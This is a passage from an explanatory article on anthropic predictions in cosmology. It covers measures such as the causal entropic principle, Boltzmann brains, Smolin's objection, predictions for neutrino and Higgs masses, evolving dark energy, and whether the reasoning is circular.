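A large vacuum energy makes space expand exponentially and reach the cutoff before many observers have appeared, so values above about ten times ours are very unlikely. De Simone and colleagues counted galaxies of at least 10¹² solar masses and allowed five billion years for observers to evolve. Among positive values, ours fitted the prediction very well. With negative values included, ours was just within two standard deviations of the mean if life can arise until the final collapse, and fitted much better if life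 stops arising once space begins to contract.

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang found a gap in this calculation. Dust that falls into a galaxy stops spreading out, so its path may never reach the cutoff, and the rule then counts everything along it. De Simone and colleagues had counted this way in universes that recollapse but not in galaxies. When the rule is applied consistently, it counts observers in a galaxy as if they had lived when its first clumps of dark matter formed, before a large vacuum energy could thin them out. The predicted vacuum energy then rises to as much as 5,000 times the observed value. Varying Q makes the mismatch worse, since a universe with three times our Q and 27 times our vacuum energy would be 729 times as likely as ours.

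### The causal entropic principle

Another approach counts only what happens within one causally connected region, called a causal diamond. It contains every event that a signal from a point just after inflation could reach and from which a signal could still return to the same place, however late. The diamond is finite if the vacuum energy is positive, because accelerating expansion eventually carries distant matter out of reach.

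Bousso and colleagues base their 2007 causal entropic principle on two conjectures. The first is that physics should describe a single causal diamond and nothing outside it. This idea comes from reasoning about black holes. If information that falls into a black hole also comes out in its radiation, a description of the inside and outside together contains two copies of the same quantum state, which quantum mechanics forbids. No observer can see both copies, so the contradiction disappears if physics describes only what one observer can access.

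The second conjecture is that the number of observations is proportional to the entropy produced in the diamond. Any observer has to use energy and release it in a less useful form, which increases entropy. The anthropic weight is therefore

ΔS = ∫ V(t) s(t) dt,

where V is the volume of the diamond at time t, measured on a grid that expands with space, and s is the rate of entropy production per unit of that volume. V effectively measures how much matter the diamond contains.

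V is small at first, reaches a maximum and then falls as matter leaves. The maximum comes at 0.23 t_Λ, where t_Λ is proportional to 1/√ρ and equals 16.7 billion years in our universe. In our universe, V therefore peaks 3.9 billion years after the big bang. With a hundred times our vacuum energy, it would peak at 0.39 billion years. The maximum value of V and the time for which V stays large are both proportional to t_Λ, so the integral of V alone is proportional to 1/ρ. If s were constant, this would exactly cancel the advantage that a flat prior gives to large values, and every tenfold range of vacuum energy would be equally likely.

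But s is not constant. Bousso and colleagues compared the main sources of entropy and found that dust heated by stars produces the most. Stars release about 7 MeV for each proton they fuse. Dust absorbs roughly half of their light and re-emits each visible photon as more than a hundred infrared ones. This increases the entropy, which is roughly the number of photons. Gas falling into giant black holes releases at most about a sixth as much energy as stars. Supernovae produce less than a tenth as much entropy as the dust, and cooling galaxies less than a hundredth.

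Entropy production peaks between 2 and 3.5 billion years after the big bang, depending on the assumed star formation history. If the vacuum energy is much larger than ours, the diamond is nearly empty by then. If it is much smaller, the diamond is larger but gains little extra entropy, because it grows most after most of the bright stars have died. The flat prior also makes such small values rare. The most likely value is the one for which the diamond is largest when entropy production peaks. Setting 0.23 t_Λ equal to 2 or 3.5 billion years gives α of about 3.8 or 1.2, respectively.

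The full calculation gives a median α of 4.5 with one star-formation history and 1.7 with another. The one-standard-deviation ranges, 0.34 to 46 and 0.19 to 11, both include our value of 1. This is a much better fit than the team got by counting observers per baryon. The principle also explains why we live at a time when matter and vacuum energy have similar densities, because most of the entropy in the diamond is produced then.

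This result depends mostly on the use of the causal diamond. Bousso and colleagues expected that counting observers in the diamond by more traditional criteria would give nearly the same result. The diamond also accounts for the factor 1/(1 + ζ) in the axion calculation by Baryakhtar and colleagues. For a given vacuum energy, the total mass in the diamond is roughly fixed, so more dark matter means less of the ordinary matter that observers are made of.

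### Objections to the causal entropic principle

The link between entropy and observers is an obvious weakness. *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) defends it as a surprisingly good approximation in the cases studied so far, but acknowledges that not all entropy comes from observers. Glowing dust, for example, produces entropy whether or not anyone lives nearby.

The principle also excludes the largest source of entropy, black-hole horizons. One black hole of ten million solar masses has an entropy of about 10⁹¹, while all the starlight in our diamond produces only about 10⁸⁶. Bousso and colleagues leave out horizon entropy because it seems to have nothing to do with observers. They add that including it would probably change little, since giant black holes grew fastest at about the same time that stars produced the most entropy.

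This does not deal with the evaporation of black holes, because the radiation they give off counts as ordinary matter entropy. Bousso and colleagues ignored evaporation because they expected a typical diamond to be empty by then. Phillips and Albrecht (2009), in *Effects of Inhomogeneity on the Causal Entropic prediction of Lambda*, point out that this is true only if matter is spread evenly. A diamond centred on a galaxy cluster keeps the cluster's matter indefinitely. After some 10⁸⁶ years, the evaporation of a single giant black hole would release far more entropy than all the stars had produced. One therefore has to average over many diamonds in the same universe, some empty and some not, and the principle does not specify how to weight them. Phillips and Albrecht found that the prediction could survive or change dramatically, depending on the weighting and on how one treats evaporation.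 They also cite work showing that the prediction can change if the curvature of space varies.

The prediction held up better against changes in astrophysics. Cline, Frey and Holder (2007), in *Predictions of the causal entropic principle for environmental conditions of the universe*, modelled in more detail how star formation depends on the vacuum energy. The observed value stayed within one standard deviation of the most likely one, and the result depended only weakly on Q. But they noted that a larger source of entropy, active at a very different time, would count against the principle, and they examined decaying dark matter as one candidate.

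### Rejecting measures with Boltzmann brains

A universe with a positive vacuum energy keeps a tiny de Sitter temperature even after every star has died and every black hole has evaporated, and this heat produces Boltzmann brains at an extremely low rate. If the vacuum lasts forever, their total number is infinite. Ordinary observers exist only while there are stars, so their number per baryon is finite. When observers are counted per baryon, all but a vanishing fraction are therefore Boltzmann brains, which would almost never see anything like our orderly universe. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang conclude that observation has ruled out this measure.

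A causal diamond has a limited size, so what matters there is whether the vacuum decays before brains form. Ordinary observers outnumber the brains if

rate of vacuum decay > rate of Boltzmann brain formation

in every vacuum in the landscape. The scale-factor cutoff has almost the same condition, with the extra requirement that the longest-lived vacuum cannot produce brains at all. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang cite evidence that string theory may satisfy the first condition, but nobody has established this for the whole landscape.

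Rejecting a measure in this way assumes that we should consider ourselves typical of a class that includes Boltzmann brains. The argument does not apply under Srednicki and Hartle's alternative, which assigns zero probability to our being Boltzmann brains. The case against the proper-time cutoff is stronger because it concerns ordinary observers who evolved slightly sooner than we did.

### Can predictions justify a measure?

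Smeenk, a philosopher of physics, argues that a probability defined by a cutoff is only as well justified as the cutoff. In the physics of gases, the motion of molecules can help justify a measure, since over a long enough time a gas may pass through its possible states in the proportions the measure gives. Some physicists hope that the endless formation of bubbles will similarly help justify a measure for the multiverse, but Smeenk regards this as speculative.

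Without such a justification, a prediction tests a theory and a measure together. If the prediction fails, a physicist can keep the theory and try another measure, which Smeenk compares to gerrymandering. Comparing two theories is harder, because each has a set of reasonable measures and their predictions may overlap. Smeenk concludes that a successful anthropic prediction shows only that a multiverse is compatible with what we observe, and reveals almost nothing about the physics that produced the multiverse.

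Bousso, Freivogel and Yang accept that a fundamental theory should eventually supply the measure. Until then, they propose looking for measures that are simple, well defined and general, and discarding any that conflict with observation. They warn against insisting on properties that merely seem reasonable. For example, many physicists once assumed that regions which inflate more should count for more, and this assumption leads to the small-Q catastrophe.

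Elimination works against the worst measures. The proper-time cutoff fails by a factor so large that no plausible change to the landscape could make it fit the data. The method is less convincing when several measures survive and physicists choose between them by how well they fit the vacuum energy, because that fit no longer counts as a successful prediction. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang suggest changing how the scale-factor cutoff treats collapsing regions in order to improve its prediction, the kind of adjustment that worries Smeenk. This criticism applies less to the causal diamond, which was motivated by black holes and which Bousso proposed as a measure in 2006, before he and his colleagues used it to calculate the vacuum energy.

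*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports no consensus on a natural measure, and Janssen still described the problem as unsolved in June 2026. According to *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025), we cannot say precisely how likely our own pocket is without an agreed measure. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) treats the lack of a measure as an objection to inflation itself, because it weakens the theory's ability to make predictions.

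*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) is more optimistic and states that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. But every region in its model ends up in the same vacuum, which makes the problem less severe. The approaches still give widely different results for the vacuum energy, as they did when Barnes and colleagues applied three of them to the same simulated stars.

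## Predictions compared with measurements

An anthropic calculation gives a probability distribution, but physicists can compare it with only one measured value, because we can observe only one universe. Several anthropic predictions have fitted the measurements poorly and some have failed, although some critics conclude from the lack of other values that no observation could ever count against such a calculation. When a prediction fails, physicists cannot tell from the failure alone which assumption was wrong.

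### Testing a distribution with one measurement

The test uses the tail probability, which is the predicted chance of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. At the 95% level, a prediction fails if the observed value falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the predicted distribution.

The star-formation calculation by Sorini and colleagues fails this test, since only 0.5% of its observers measure a vacuum energy as small as ours. The failure is evidence against the combination of choices behind the calculation: the flat prior, stars as the proxy for observers, the assumption that we are typical, the counting rule, and letting only the vacuum energy vary. A different prior or fewer stars at large α could make the prediction agree with the measurement, but we cannot tell from the measured value which change, if any, is correct.

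A laboratory scientist who gets an unexpected reading can check for a faulty instrument by changing it and repeating the experiment. Measuring a constant again gives the same number, so physicists need separate evidence about the assumptions behind a prediction to find out which one is wrong. For example, if string theory supplied the prior and better simulations settled the number of stars, a small tail probability would point to the remaining assumptions.

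Alexander Vilenkin notes in *Anthropic predictions* that an anthropic distribution has an intrinsic width that better calculations cannot remove. In most of physics, by contrast, theory and measurement agree more closely as both improve.

Testing many constants would help to judge the method. In *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature*, Vilenkin expected a few predictions out of many to be wrong even if the method is sound. With twenty independent predictions at the 95% level, the chance of at least one failure is 64%, and the chance of four or more is below 2%. Such a tally is informative only if physicists fix their assumptions in advance and count the failures.

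### Smolin's objection

In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), the physicist Lee Smolin argues that the anthropic principle cannot be part of science. He relies on Karl Popper's criterion, which requires a theory to make predictions for feasible experiments that could show one of its premises to be false. The first premise he considers is that a very large ensemble of universes with different constants exists, and that we can observe only our own. The second is that the constants are distributed at random across the ensemble and that values like ours are rare.

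At least one universe in such an ensemble will have any property we discover in ours, so no discovery can contradict the first premise. Under the second premise, our universe is already improbable, so Smolin concludes that even a statistical prediction is impossible.

The last step does not follow if we also assume that we are typical observers. Our vacuum energy can be extremely rare among all universes and still be ordinary among those that contain observers, which are the ones the anthropic prediction is about. Smolin knew this but considered the assumption of typicality too unreliable to use. His main evidence was that the probability of our value falls sharply when Q, the amplitude of primordial density fluctuations, is also allowed to vary.

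Smolin also pointed to the doomsday argument. Someone who assumes that she is typical of all humans who will ever live may conclude that roughly as many people will live after her as before her. Anyone who reasoned this way a thousand years ago was wrong, and Smolin observed that the argument has failed in every case we can check. But this check is biased towards failures, because later births can refute the conclusion, but nobody can confirm it until births stop.

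Smolin was open to a multiverse theory if it had a mechanism that gave nearly all universes with life some further property. The property had to be one that life does not need, that no known law implies, and that a feasible experiment could show to be absent. In his own proposal, cosmological natural selection, each black hole produces a new universe with slightly different constants. Universes that make many black holes have the most descendants, so a small change to almost any of our constants should reduce the number of black holes.

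Smolin's theory implies a low maximum mass for neutron stars, because a lower maximum lets more collapsing stars become black holes. Smolin first set the maximum at 1.6 solar masses, and later at 2. Astronomers have since measured neutron stars of 2.08 ± 0.07 and 2.35 ± 0.17 solar masses, which counts strongly against the theory. Even this test assumes that our universe is typical. *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* points out that Smolin's premises imply only that most universes are nearly optimal for making black holes, so a defender could always say that ours is an exception.

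### The replies

In an exchange of letters, *Smolin vs. Susskind* (Susskind and Smolin, 2004), the physicist Leonard Susskind replied to Smolin that Weinberg had taken a real risk. If selection is the only reason the vacuum energy is small, it should not be far below the largest value that allows galaxies to form, yet nearly every physicist Susskind knew was certain that it was exactly zero.

Susskind also described a planet permanently covered in cloud, whose inhabitants can never see another planet. They explain their mild climate by supposing that there are many planets and that life arises only where water is liquid. If they measured their average temperature and found that it was 50 °C to a hundred decimal places, exactly midway between freezing and boiling, they should conclude that something other than selection sets it, because life does not need such precision. In the same way, observations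 within one universe could count against an anthropic explanation.

In *Living in the Multiverse*, Weinberg (2005) replied to the complaint that other universes are unobservable. He argued that a theory can have unobservable parts as long as enough of its predictions can be tested to give us confidence in it. Susskind gave the example of quarks, which nobody can isolate but which physicists accept because the theory explains so much else. However, the theory of quarks has passed many precise tests, and the multiverse has not.

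*The fine-tuning problems of particle physics and anthropic mechanisms* (2007) argues that neither "anthropic" nor "multiverse" is a theory. It says physicists should test the theories that imply a multiverse, ideally through features common to all the universes those theories allow. It acknowledges that this will be hard in a string landscape where almost anything seems possible.

These replies show that a fully specified package can fail. They do not address Smolin's worry that its defenders can keep revising it after it fails, so predictions made before the measurement matter most.

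### Neutrino masses

Neutrinos are very light particles that rarely interact with anything. Huge numbers of them remain from the early universe, and they move too fast to collect in young galaxies, so they slow the growth of cosmic structure. Tegmark, Vilenkin and Pogosian proposed in *Anthropic predictions for neutrino masses* (2005) that observer selection explains why the masses are small. They kept the other constants fixed and used the amount of matter in large galaxies as a proxy for the number of observers.

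If neutrinos make up a fraction f of all matter, density variations grow as the size of the universe raised to the power

p = ¼[√(25 − 24f) − 1].

If neutrinos have no mass, the power p is 1 and the variations eventually grow about 6,600-fold. If the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to 1 electronvolt (eV), f is about 6.6% and p falls to 0.96. Because the total growth is so large, this small drop in p reduces the final variations by about a quarter, even after allowing for the neutrinos' own contribution to the matter density.

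The prior depends on how the neutrino masses vary. If all three vary independently, the prior for their sum m is proportional to m², because a larger total can be divided among three masses in more ways. This predicts a sum of about 3 eV and differences of about 1 eV between the masses. Experiments had already shown that the differences are at most about 0.05 eV, so Tegmark and colleagues preferred a model in which one parameter sets all three masses. Its prior is flat in m, and it predicts with 90% confidence that the sum is between 0.1 and 5 eV.

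The way neutrinos change from one kind to another implies that the three neutrino masses add up to at least 0.06 eV. In 2025 the KATRIN experiment, which measures the energies of electrons from decaying tritium, reported an upper limit of 0.45 eV on the mass of a single neutrino, or roughly 1.35 eV for the sum. That leaves much of the predicted range open. Cosmological limits are much tighter. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey, combined with measurements of the cosmic background radiation, put the sum below 0.064 eV if dark energy is constant, and below 0.16 eV if it can change in a simple way.

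The first of these limits lies outside the predicted range. The distribution is almost flat near zero, so if 5% of observers measure less than 0.1 eV, about 3% measure less than 0.064 eV. The prediction therefore fails at the 90% level and barely passes at the 95% level. With the weaker limit, the prediction could still be right.

A different prior would remove the problem. In some models the neutrinos' masses are small because they mix with much heavier particles, and the prior is then proportional to 1/√m. With this prior, the chance of a sum below 0.064 eV rises to very roughly 20%. Tegmark and colleagues mentioned it in 2005, before the strict limits existed, but did not base their main prediction on it.

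In 2004, Pogosian, Vilenkin and Tegmark found in *Anthropic predictions for vacuum energy and neutrino masses* that the predicted vacuum energy fits the measured value better if neutrinos have mass, because massive neutrinos suppress galaxy formation. But neutrino masses that sum to only 0.06 eV weaken the density variations by less than 2%, too little to improve the fit much.

### The weak scale and the light quarks

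The weak scale v, about 246 GeV, is the energy that sets the masses of quarks and electrons. Quantum effects tend to push it towards the highest energies at which the theory applies. If v² had a flat prior up to the square of the Planck energy, the chance of a value as small as the measured one would be below 10⁻³². This mismatch is called the hierarchy problem.

Agrawal, Barr, Donoghue and Seckel proposed an anthropic solution in 1998, based on the limit of about five times the observed v, beyond which only hydrogen would exist if nothing else changed. In 2008 Damour and Donoghue narrowed the range by studying what holds heavy nuclei together. Part of the nuclear force comes from pions, which become heavier as the up and down quarks do. Heavy nuclei would fall apart if the combined mass of these two quarks were more than 64% above its actual value. Very small values of v cause a different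 problem: the proton becomes heavier than the neutron, and hydrogen atoms are no longer stable. Together these conditions give

0.39 < v/v_observed < 1.64.

If v² has a flat prior and every value in this range has the same anthropic weight, the chance of a v no larger than ours is about 33%. With only the 1998 upper limit, the chance is 4%. Both calculations agree with the measured value, but neither predicted it, because physicists had already known v for decades.

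The limits also depend on what life needs. Weinberg discusses an analysis by Craig Hogan, who required that the universe not turn entirely into neutrons and that two protons be able to fuse as they do in the Sun. These conditions confine the electron's mass and the difference between the quark masses to a small region. Weinberg replies that stars could burn hydrogen by another reaction, in which two protons and an electron combine. In that case, the only requirement is that one combination of the masses lie between 1.2 and 3.4 MeV, a fairly wide range.

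Unlike the anthropic explanation, most solutions to the hierarchy problem, such as supersymmetry (which gives every known particle a heavier partner), require new particles near the weak scale. Weinberg wrote in 2005 that anthropic selection would let physicists stop looking for such solutions. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which began taking data a few years later, has found none of these particles. The anthropic explanation leads us to expect this result, but the result is only modest evidence for it, because the particles could exist and be too heavy for the LHC to produce.

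### The Higgs mass

Several groups predicted the mass of the Higgs boson before CERN announced its discovery in July 2012. The measured value is 125 GeV.

In 2006, Feldstein, Hall and Watari published the most directly anthropic prediction. They assumed that the Standard Model holds almost up to the Planck energy and that the strength of the Higgs field's self-interaction varies between universes. A weaker self-interaction gives a lighter Higgs boson, but if the self-interaction is too weak, our vacuum soon decays into one where atoms cannot exist. They also assumed a prior that strongly favours weak self-interactions, so most observers should live in universes where the self-interaction is only slightly stronger than the minimum needed to prevent this early decay. They predicted a most probable Higgs mass of 106 GeV, with typical values extending above it by 25/p GeV, where p describes how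 steeply the prior favours weak self-interactions.

The measured Higgs mass is 19 GeV above the most probable value. Whether this counts against the prediction depends on p, which no theory supplied. If p is about 1, the prediction is vague and compatible with the measurement. If p is 5, the typical spread is only 5 GeV and the prediction fails badly. Feldstein and colleagues also considered a very hot early universe, which would have made vacuum decay easier and raised the most probable mass to 118 GeV.

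Hall and Nomura made a sharper prediction of the Higgs mass in 2009. They assumed that supersymmetry exists but has no effect below about 10¹⁴ GeV, and relied on a multiverse to explain why the weak scale is so much lower. They obtained a range of 128 to 141 GeV, with 141 ± 2 GeV in the simplest versions. The simplest versions have failed, and the measured mass is slightly below the whole range. The result counts mainly against this form of supersymmetry, which produced the numbers. Anthropic selection was used only to explain the gap between the two energies.

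The measured Higgs mass fits "split supersymmetry", in which only some of the partner particles are light. Weinberg gave the theory's predicted range as 120 to 165 GeV. The theory also allows for a long-lived partner of the gluon (the particle that carries the strong force), which the LHC has not found. In 2009 Shaposhnikov and Wetterich made the closest prediction, about 126 GeV with an uncertainty of a few GeV. They derived it from a hypothesis about how gravity behaves at very high energies, not from anthropic selection.

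### A constant more finely set than life requires

The strong-force angle θ, like the temperature of exactly 50 °C in Susskind's example, seems more finely tuned than observers require. It is below about 10⁻⁹, yet a value of 0.01 would probably leave the chemical elements much as they are. If observers can exist at any angle up to 0.01 and the prior is flat, the chance of an angle below 10⁻⁹ is one in ten million.

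Anthropic selection on θ itself therefore does not explain why θ is so small. Most physicists look for a mechanism, such as the one that predicts axions. The example shows that a constant can be extraordinarily small for a reason other than anthropic selection. It does not refute the anthropic explanation of the vacuum energy, but the vacuum energy might also have such a reason, even though nobody has found one.

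Defenders of anthropic reasoning have suggested that selection could act on θ indirectly. Observers may need dark matter, and if axions supply it, most observers will live in universes that have axions, and the axion mechanism also makes θ small. It is unclear whether the need for dark matter would make the mechanism work as precisely as it does. In 2017, Kaloper and Terning proposed that selecting a small vacuum energy might also select a small θ, because θ contributes to the vacuum energy. Dine and colleagues examined both ideas in 2018 and found that the second works only in limited circumstances.

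| Constant | Main assumptions | Anthropic expectation | Date | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of neutrino masses | Flat prior; large galaxies as proxy | 0.1 to 5 eV (90%) | 2005 | 0.06 to 0.064 eV, or up to 0.16 eV if dark energy changes |
| Weak scale, relative to ours | Only v varies; life needs hydrogen and heavy nuclei | 0.39 to 1.64 | 2008 | 1 (already known) |
| Higgs mass | Prior favours a weak self-interaction | 106 GeV, with a spread of 25/p GeV above it | 2006 | 125 GeV |
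| Higgs mass | Supersymmetry only at very high energies | 128 to 141 GeV | 2009 | 125 GeV |
| θ | Flat prior; life tolerates angles up to 0.01 | 0.00025 to 0.00975 (95%) | – | below 10⁻⁹ |

### If dark energy is changing

The calculations described so far all treat the vacuum energy as constant in time. Astronomers use the broader term "dark energy" for whatever is accelerating the expansion of the universe, and describe it by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A constant vacuum energy has w = −1. The density falls as space expands if w is greater than −1, and rises if w is less than −1.

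The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona traces the history of the universe's expansion by mapping galaxies and measuring a characteristic distance between them, left over from sound waves in the early universe. Its second results, published in March 2025, favoured changing dark energy over a constant by 3.1 standard deviations when combined with measurements of the cosmic background radiation. Physicists usually require 5 to claim a discovery. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which set of supernovae was used, and a later recalibration of one set reduced the 4.2 to 3.2.

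These analyses use a simple formula,

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Using the DESI results, the background radiation and the recalibrated supernovae, Huang (2026), in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, finds w₀ = −0.81 ± 0.06 and w_a = −0.71 ± 0.22. On this fit, w was below −1 until the universe reached about 73% of its present size and has been above −1 since.

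Confirmation that dark energy changes over time would refute one anthropic prediction. In 2003 Garriga and Vilenkin argued that if the vacuum energy comes from a single slowly changing field, the change should be too slow to distinguish w from −1. Vilenkin allowed for exceptions in models with several fields. Anthropic selection could still apply in another form, because something must cancel the huge quantum contributions to the vacuum energy, and a changing field does not do that by itself. But some anthropic weights would need recalculating. Sorini and colleagues, for example, assumed that the acceleration never changes when they counted stars that form in the distant future.

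Huang has built a model in which dark energy changes over time. The model combines a negative vacuum energy with the positive energy of a very light axion field. The field eventually rolls down its potential, the sum of the two energies becomes negative, and the universe collapses. The priors are flat in the negative vacuum energy, in the starting position of the field and in the logarithm of the axion's mass.

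Huang weights each universe by how long observers can exist in it. This period starts when regions the size of those that form large galaxies begin to collapse, and ends when the field's energy no longer outweighs the negative vacuum energy. Observations made at the same cosmic time count once, so a universe full of stars has no more weight than one with a few galaxies. Starkman and Trotta's count of observations needed an arbitrary lower limit on the vacuum energy. Huang's universes typically last a few tens of billions of years, which keeps the total finite.

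For each universe, Huang then picks a random moment within this period. Matter makes up between 10% and 90% of the total density in 43% of cases, or in 39% if the prior is flat in the axion's mass. Other choices for the end of the period give between 31% and 48%. In this model, it is therefore unsurprising that matter and dark energy have similar densities today. Huang acknowledges that the model does not explain why the negative vacuum energy is so much smaller than particle physics suggests.

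The testable prediction comes from universes where matter makes up about 31.5% of the density, as in ours. In these universes, w starts close to −1 and then rises at an increasing rate. A very slow change is unlikely under the prior because the field would have to start almost exactly at the top of its energy curve, and a very fast change would leave observers little time. Only the argument against fast change depends on selection, so confirming the prediction would support the model's physics more than its way of weighting universes.

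The data fit this behaviour slightly better than they fit a constant. A measure of the departure from constant dark energy differs from zero by 2.7 standard deviations. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, Huang's formula for a field of this kind beats a constant by 3 points, which is weak evidence. The simple formula with w₀ and w_a beats a constant by 8.2 points. It does better than Huang's because it lets w cross −1. The field in Huang's model cannot have w below −1, so the model is wrong if further data confirm the crossing.

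### Testing theories of what life needs

Sandora turns the usual test round. Instead of assuming what life needs and predicting a constant, he takes the measured constants as given and asks which theories of habitability would make them typical. In his calculation the number of observers in a universe is a product,

(protons) × (stars per proton) × (observers per star),

and the last factor depends strongly on what one assumes about life. If a condition for life would place most observers in universes unlike ours, the multiverse and that condition are unlikely both to be true. Future research on life in our own galaxy could then show whether the condition holds.

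For example, suppose biologists give equal credence to two theories of life. In a multiverse, one observer in 1,000 would measure constants like ours if the first theory is true, and one in five would if the second is. Someone who believes in the multiverse should therefore favour the second theory by 200 to 1, while someone who believes in a single universe with fixed constants should still give each theory 50%. Learning that the first theory is true would then lower the odds of the multiverse by a factor of about 100, while learning that the second is true would only double them.

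A successful prediction is therefore weak evidence in any one case, but a failed one can be strong evidence. Sandora addresses this by testing many conditions for life. Ten independent tests that each doubled the odds would together multiply them by about 1,000. Sandora's tests are only partly independent, however, because they all use the same constants and assume that we are typical.

His 2025 calculation covers the strengths of electromagnetism and gravity, the masses of the electron and the two light quarks, and the density of galaxies. It disfavours some theories of the origin of life, as well as high estimates of how often planets are made uninhabitable by galactic events such as supernovae and close encounters between stars. Totani and colleagues, by contrast, relied on lethal supernovae being frequent to make our vacuum energy look typical. The two calculations vary different constants,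 so they need not conflict, but evidence about where life survives in our galaxy would be relevant to both.

Sandora also finds that some physical theories are less likely if there is a multiverse. One such theory holds both that dark matter is left over from a hot early universe and that the excess of matter over antimatter arose very early, at high energies. Experiments that identify dark matter could test part of this prediction without finding any life beyond the Earth.

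## Is the argument circular?

Critics often call anthropic reasoning circular, but they mean several different things by it. Some say we already know we exist, so our existence cannot be evidence for anything. Others say that life plays no part in the supposed predictions, that physicists take their inputs from the universe they want to explain, or that they adjust their assumptions until the answer fits. Still others object that physicists infer a multiverse from fine-tuning and then use it to explain the fine-tuning. These complaints need separate answers, and some are much stronger than others.

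### Using a fact we already know

In the Bayesian account of evidence, E supports a theory T if learning E raises the probability of T:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

If we are already certain of E, then P(E) and P(E | T) both equal 1, and conditioning on E leaves the probability of T unchanged. So it seems that nothing we already know can support a theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this "problem of old evidence" in 1980. Astronomers had known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it, yet nearly everyone counts the drift as evidence for his theory.

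A common answer is to set the known fact aside and ask how probable each theory would make it. This is stranger for our own existence than for Mercury's orbit, because nobody has ever been unsure whether they exist. But the calculation only needs the probability of observers under each theory, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was ever in doubt.

A known fact can also change how surprising another fact is. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, discuss an example from the philosopher John Earman, based on Dirac's large numbers. Let C be the coincidence between the numbers and L the fact that life like ours exists now. Dirac's theory D, in which gravity weakens, makes C practically certain. The standard theory S makes it improbable at a random time, say one chance in 1,000. If the theories start out equally probable, C favours Dirac's by 1,000 to 1. Once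 we include L, the odds become

P(D | C, L) / P(S | C, L) = [P(C | L, D) / P(C | L, S)] × [P(L | D) / P(L | S)].

Dicke showed that anyone living at a time suitable for life should expect C in the standard theory too, so the first ratio is about 1. If life is equally probable in both theories, the second ratio is also 1, and Dirac's theory loses its whole advantage. Dirac knew that he existed, but he wrongly left this fact out when he judged how surprising the coincidence was.

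If the prior for the vacuum energy is flat and extends far beyond the anthropic range, a value inside that range is extremely improbable. Given that someone measures the value, it is certain to be inside. Both probabilities are correct, but only the second is conditioned on everything we know.

Anthropic reasoning does not imply that our existence causes the constants to have their values. In 1973 the physicists C. B. Collins and Stephen Hawking asked why the universe looks the same in every direction and answered, "because we are here". Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*, argues that anthropic reasoning is respectable only if it does not try to explain the universe by our existence. Scientists who correct for their own position have to mention themselves, and she points out that doing so can make their conclusions more objective.

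### Whether life does any work

Smolin accepts Dicke's argument, but in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* he says the premise about life is unnecessary in other famous cases. One is the astrophysicist Fred Hoyle's prediction of an energy level in the carbon nucleus, which many writers describe as the only anthropic prediction that experiments have confirmed.

Stars make carbon from helium in two steps. First, two helium nuclei form beryllium-8, which falls apart after about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. Occasionally a third helium nucleus hits it before then and turns it into carbon. When Hoyle studied this process in 1953, he found that the carbon would turn into oxygen too quickly for much to survive. Carbon would form fast enough only if there were a resonance, meaning that the colliding nuclei had almost exactly the energy of one of the carbon nucleus's possible states. Hoyle calculated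 that carbon needed a state about 7.68 MeV above its lowest one, which would speed up production about ten million times. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology looked for this state by firing nuclei of heavy hydrogen at nitrogen, and found it at 7.68 ± 0.03 MeV.

Kragh, in *When is a prediction anthropic?*, found no sign that Hoyle was thinking about life when he made his prediction. Hoyle wanted to account for the amounts of carbon, oxygen and neon that astronomers observe. He first connected the relevant nuclear energy levels with life in a 1965 book, and the story that his prediction was anthropic became common only in the 1980s. Kragh compares the case with Dirac's prediction of the positron. Even if life turned out to depend on positrons, Dirac's prediction would not have been anthropic, because he did not use that dependence to make it.

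The history does not settle the logical question, since someone else could have reasoned from the existence of life. In his *Editorial note*, Ellis accepts that Hoyle did not make the connection at the time but still considers the energy level an anthropic requirement, because life as we know it needs carbon. It is unclear how exact this requirement is. Calculations in 1989 found that stars would still make suitable amounts of carbon and oxygen if the level were 0.06 MeV higher. Later work found that changing the force between protons and neutrons by only 0.5% would leave stars making plenty of carbon or plenty of oxygen, but not both.

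Smolin's objection is about logic, and it applies even if the requirement is exact. He lays out the argument as follows:

1. Life needs carbon.
2. The universe contains plenty of carbon.
3. Given the known physics, it could do so only if carbon has a certain energy level.
4. Therefore, carbon has this energy level.

The argument is just as strong without its first line. Smolin suggests asking what physicists would have questioned if the experiment had found nothing. They would have looked for a mistake in the nuclear physics or for another source of carbon, but would have had no reason to doubt that life needs carbon.

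Smolin says the same about Weinberg's bound. Galaxies could not have formed if the vacuum energy were too large, so their existence limits how large it can be. This inference requires no assumptions about life or other universes. Smolin is right about both cases if the aim is only to infer one fact about our universe from another. The multiverse version of the bound also aims to explain why we find ourselves in a region with galaxies when most regions have none. That explanation relies on observers needing galaxies.

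The objection does not extend to probability distributions. The fact that our region has galaxies rules out regions without any, but it does not favour regions with many galaxies over regions with few. We have to count observers and assume that we are typical of them to favour regions with many.

One can derive the usual distribution without mentioning life. Suppose someone picks a proton at random from regions with equal amounts of matter and finds that it is in a large galaxy. With a flat prior, the probability of each vacuum energy is then proportional to the share of matter in such galaxies at that energy, as Martel and colleagues assumed. But astronomers started from where they live rather than from a random proton, and if observers need galaxies, that place had to be in a galaxy whatever the vacuum energy. The assumption that we are typical observers takes the place of the random choice.

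Smolin's own test also shows that life matters here. When a calculation makes our vacuum energy look improbable, as Sorini and colleagues' does, a natural response is to question the assumption that every star is equally likely to have observers. Totani and colleagues changed that assumption when they allowed for lethal supernovae. Smolin attacks Weinberg's distribution on different grounds, arguing that the assumption of typicality is unreliable.

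### Inputs from our own universe

Every calculation of the vacuum energy uses facts about our universe, such as the strength of its early density variations, how its galaxies form stars and the values of its other constants.

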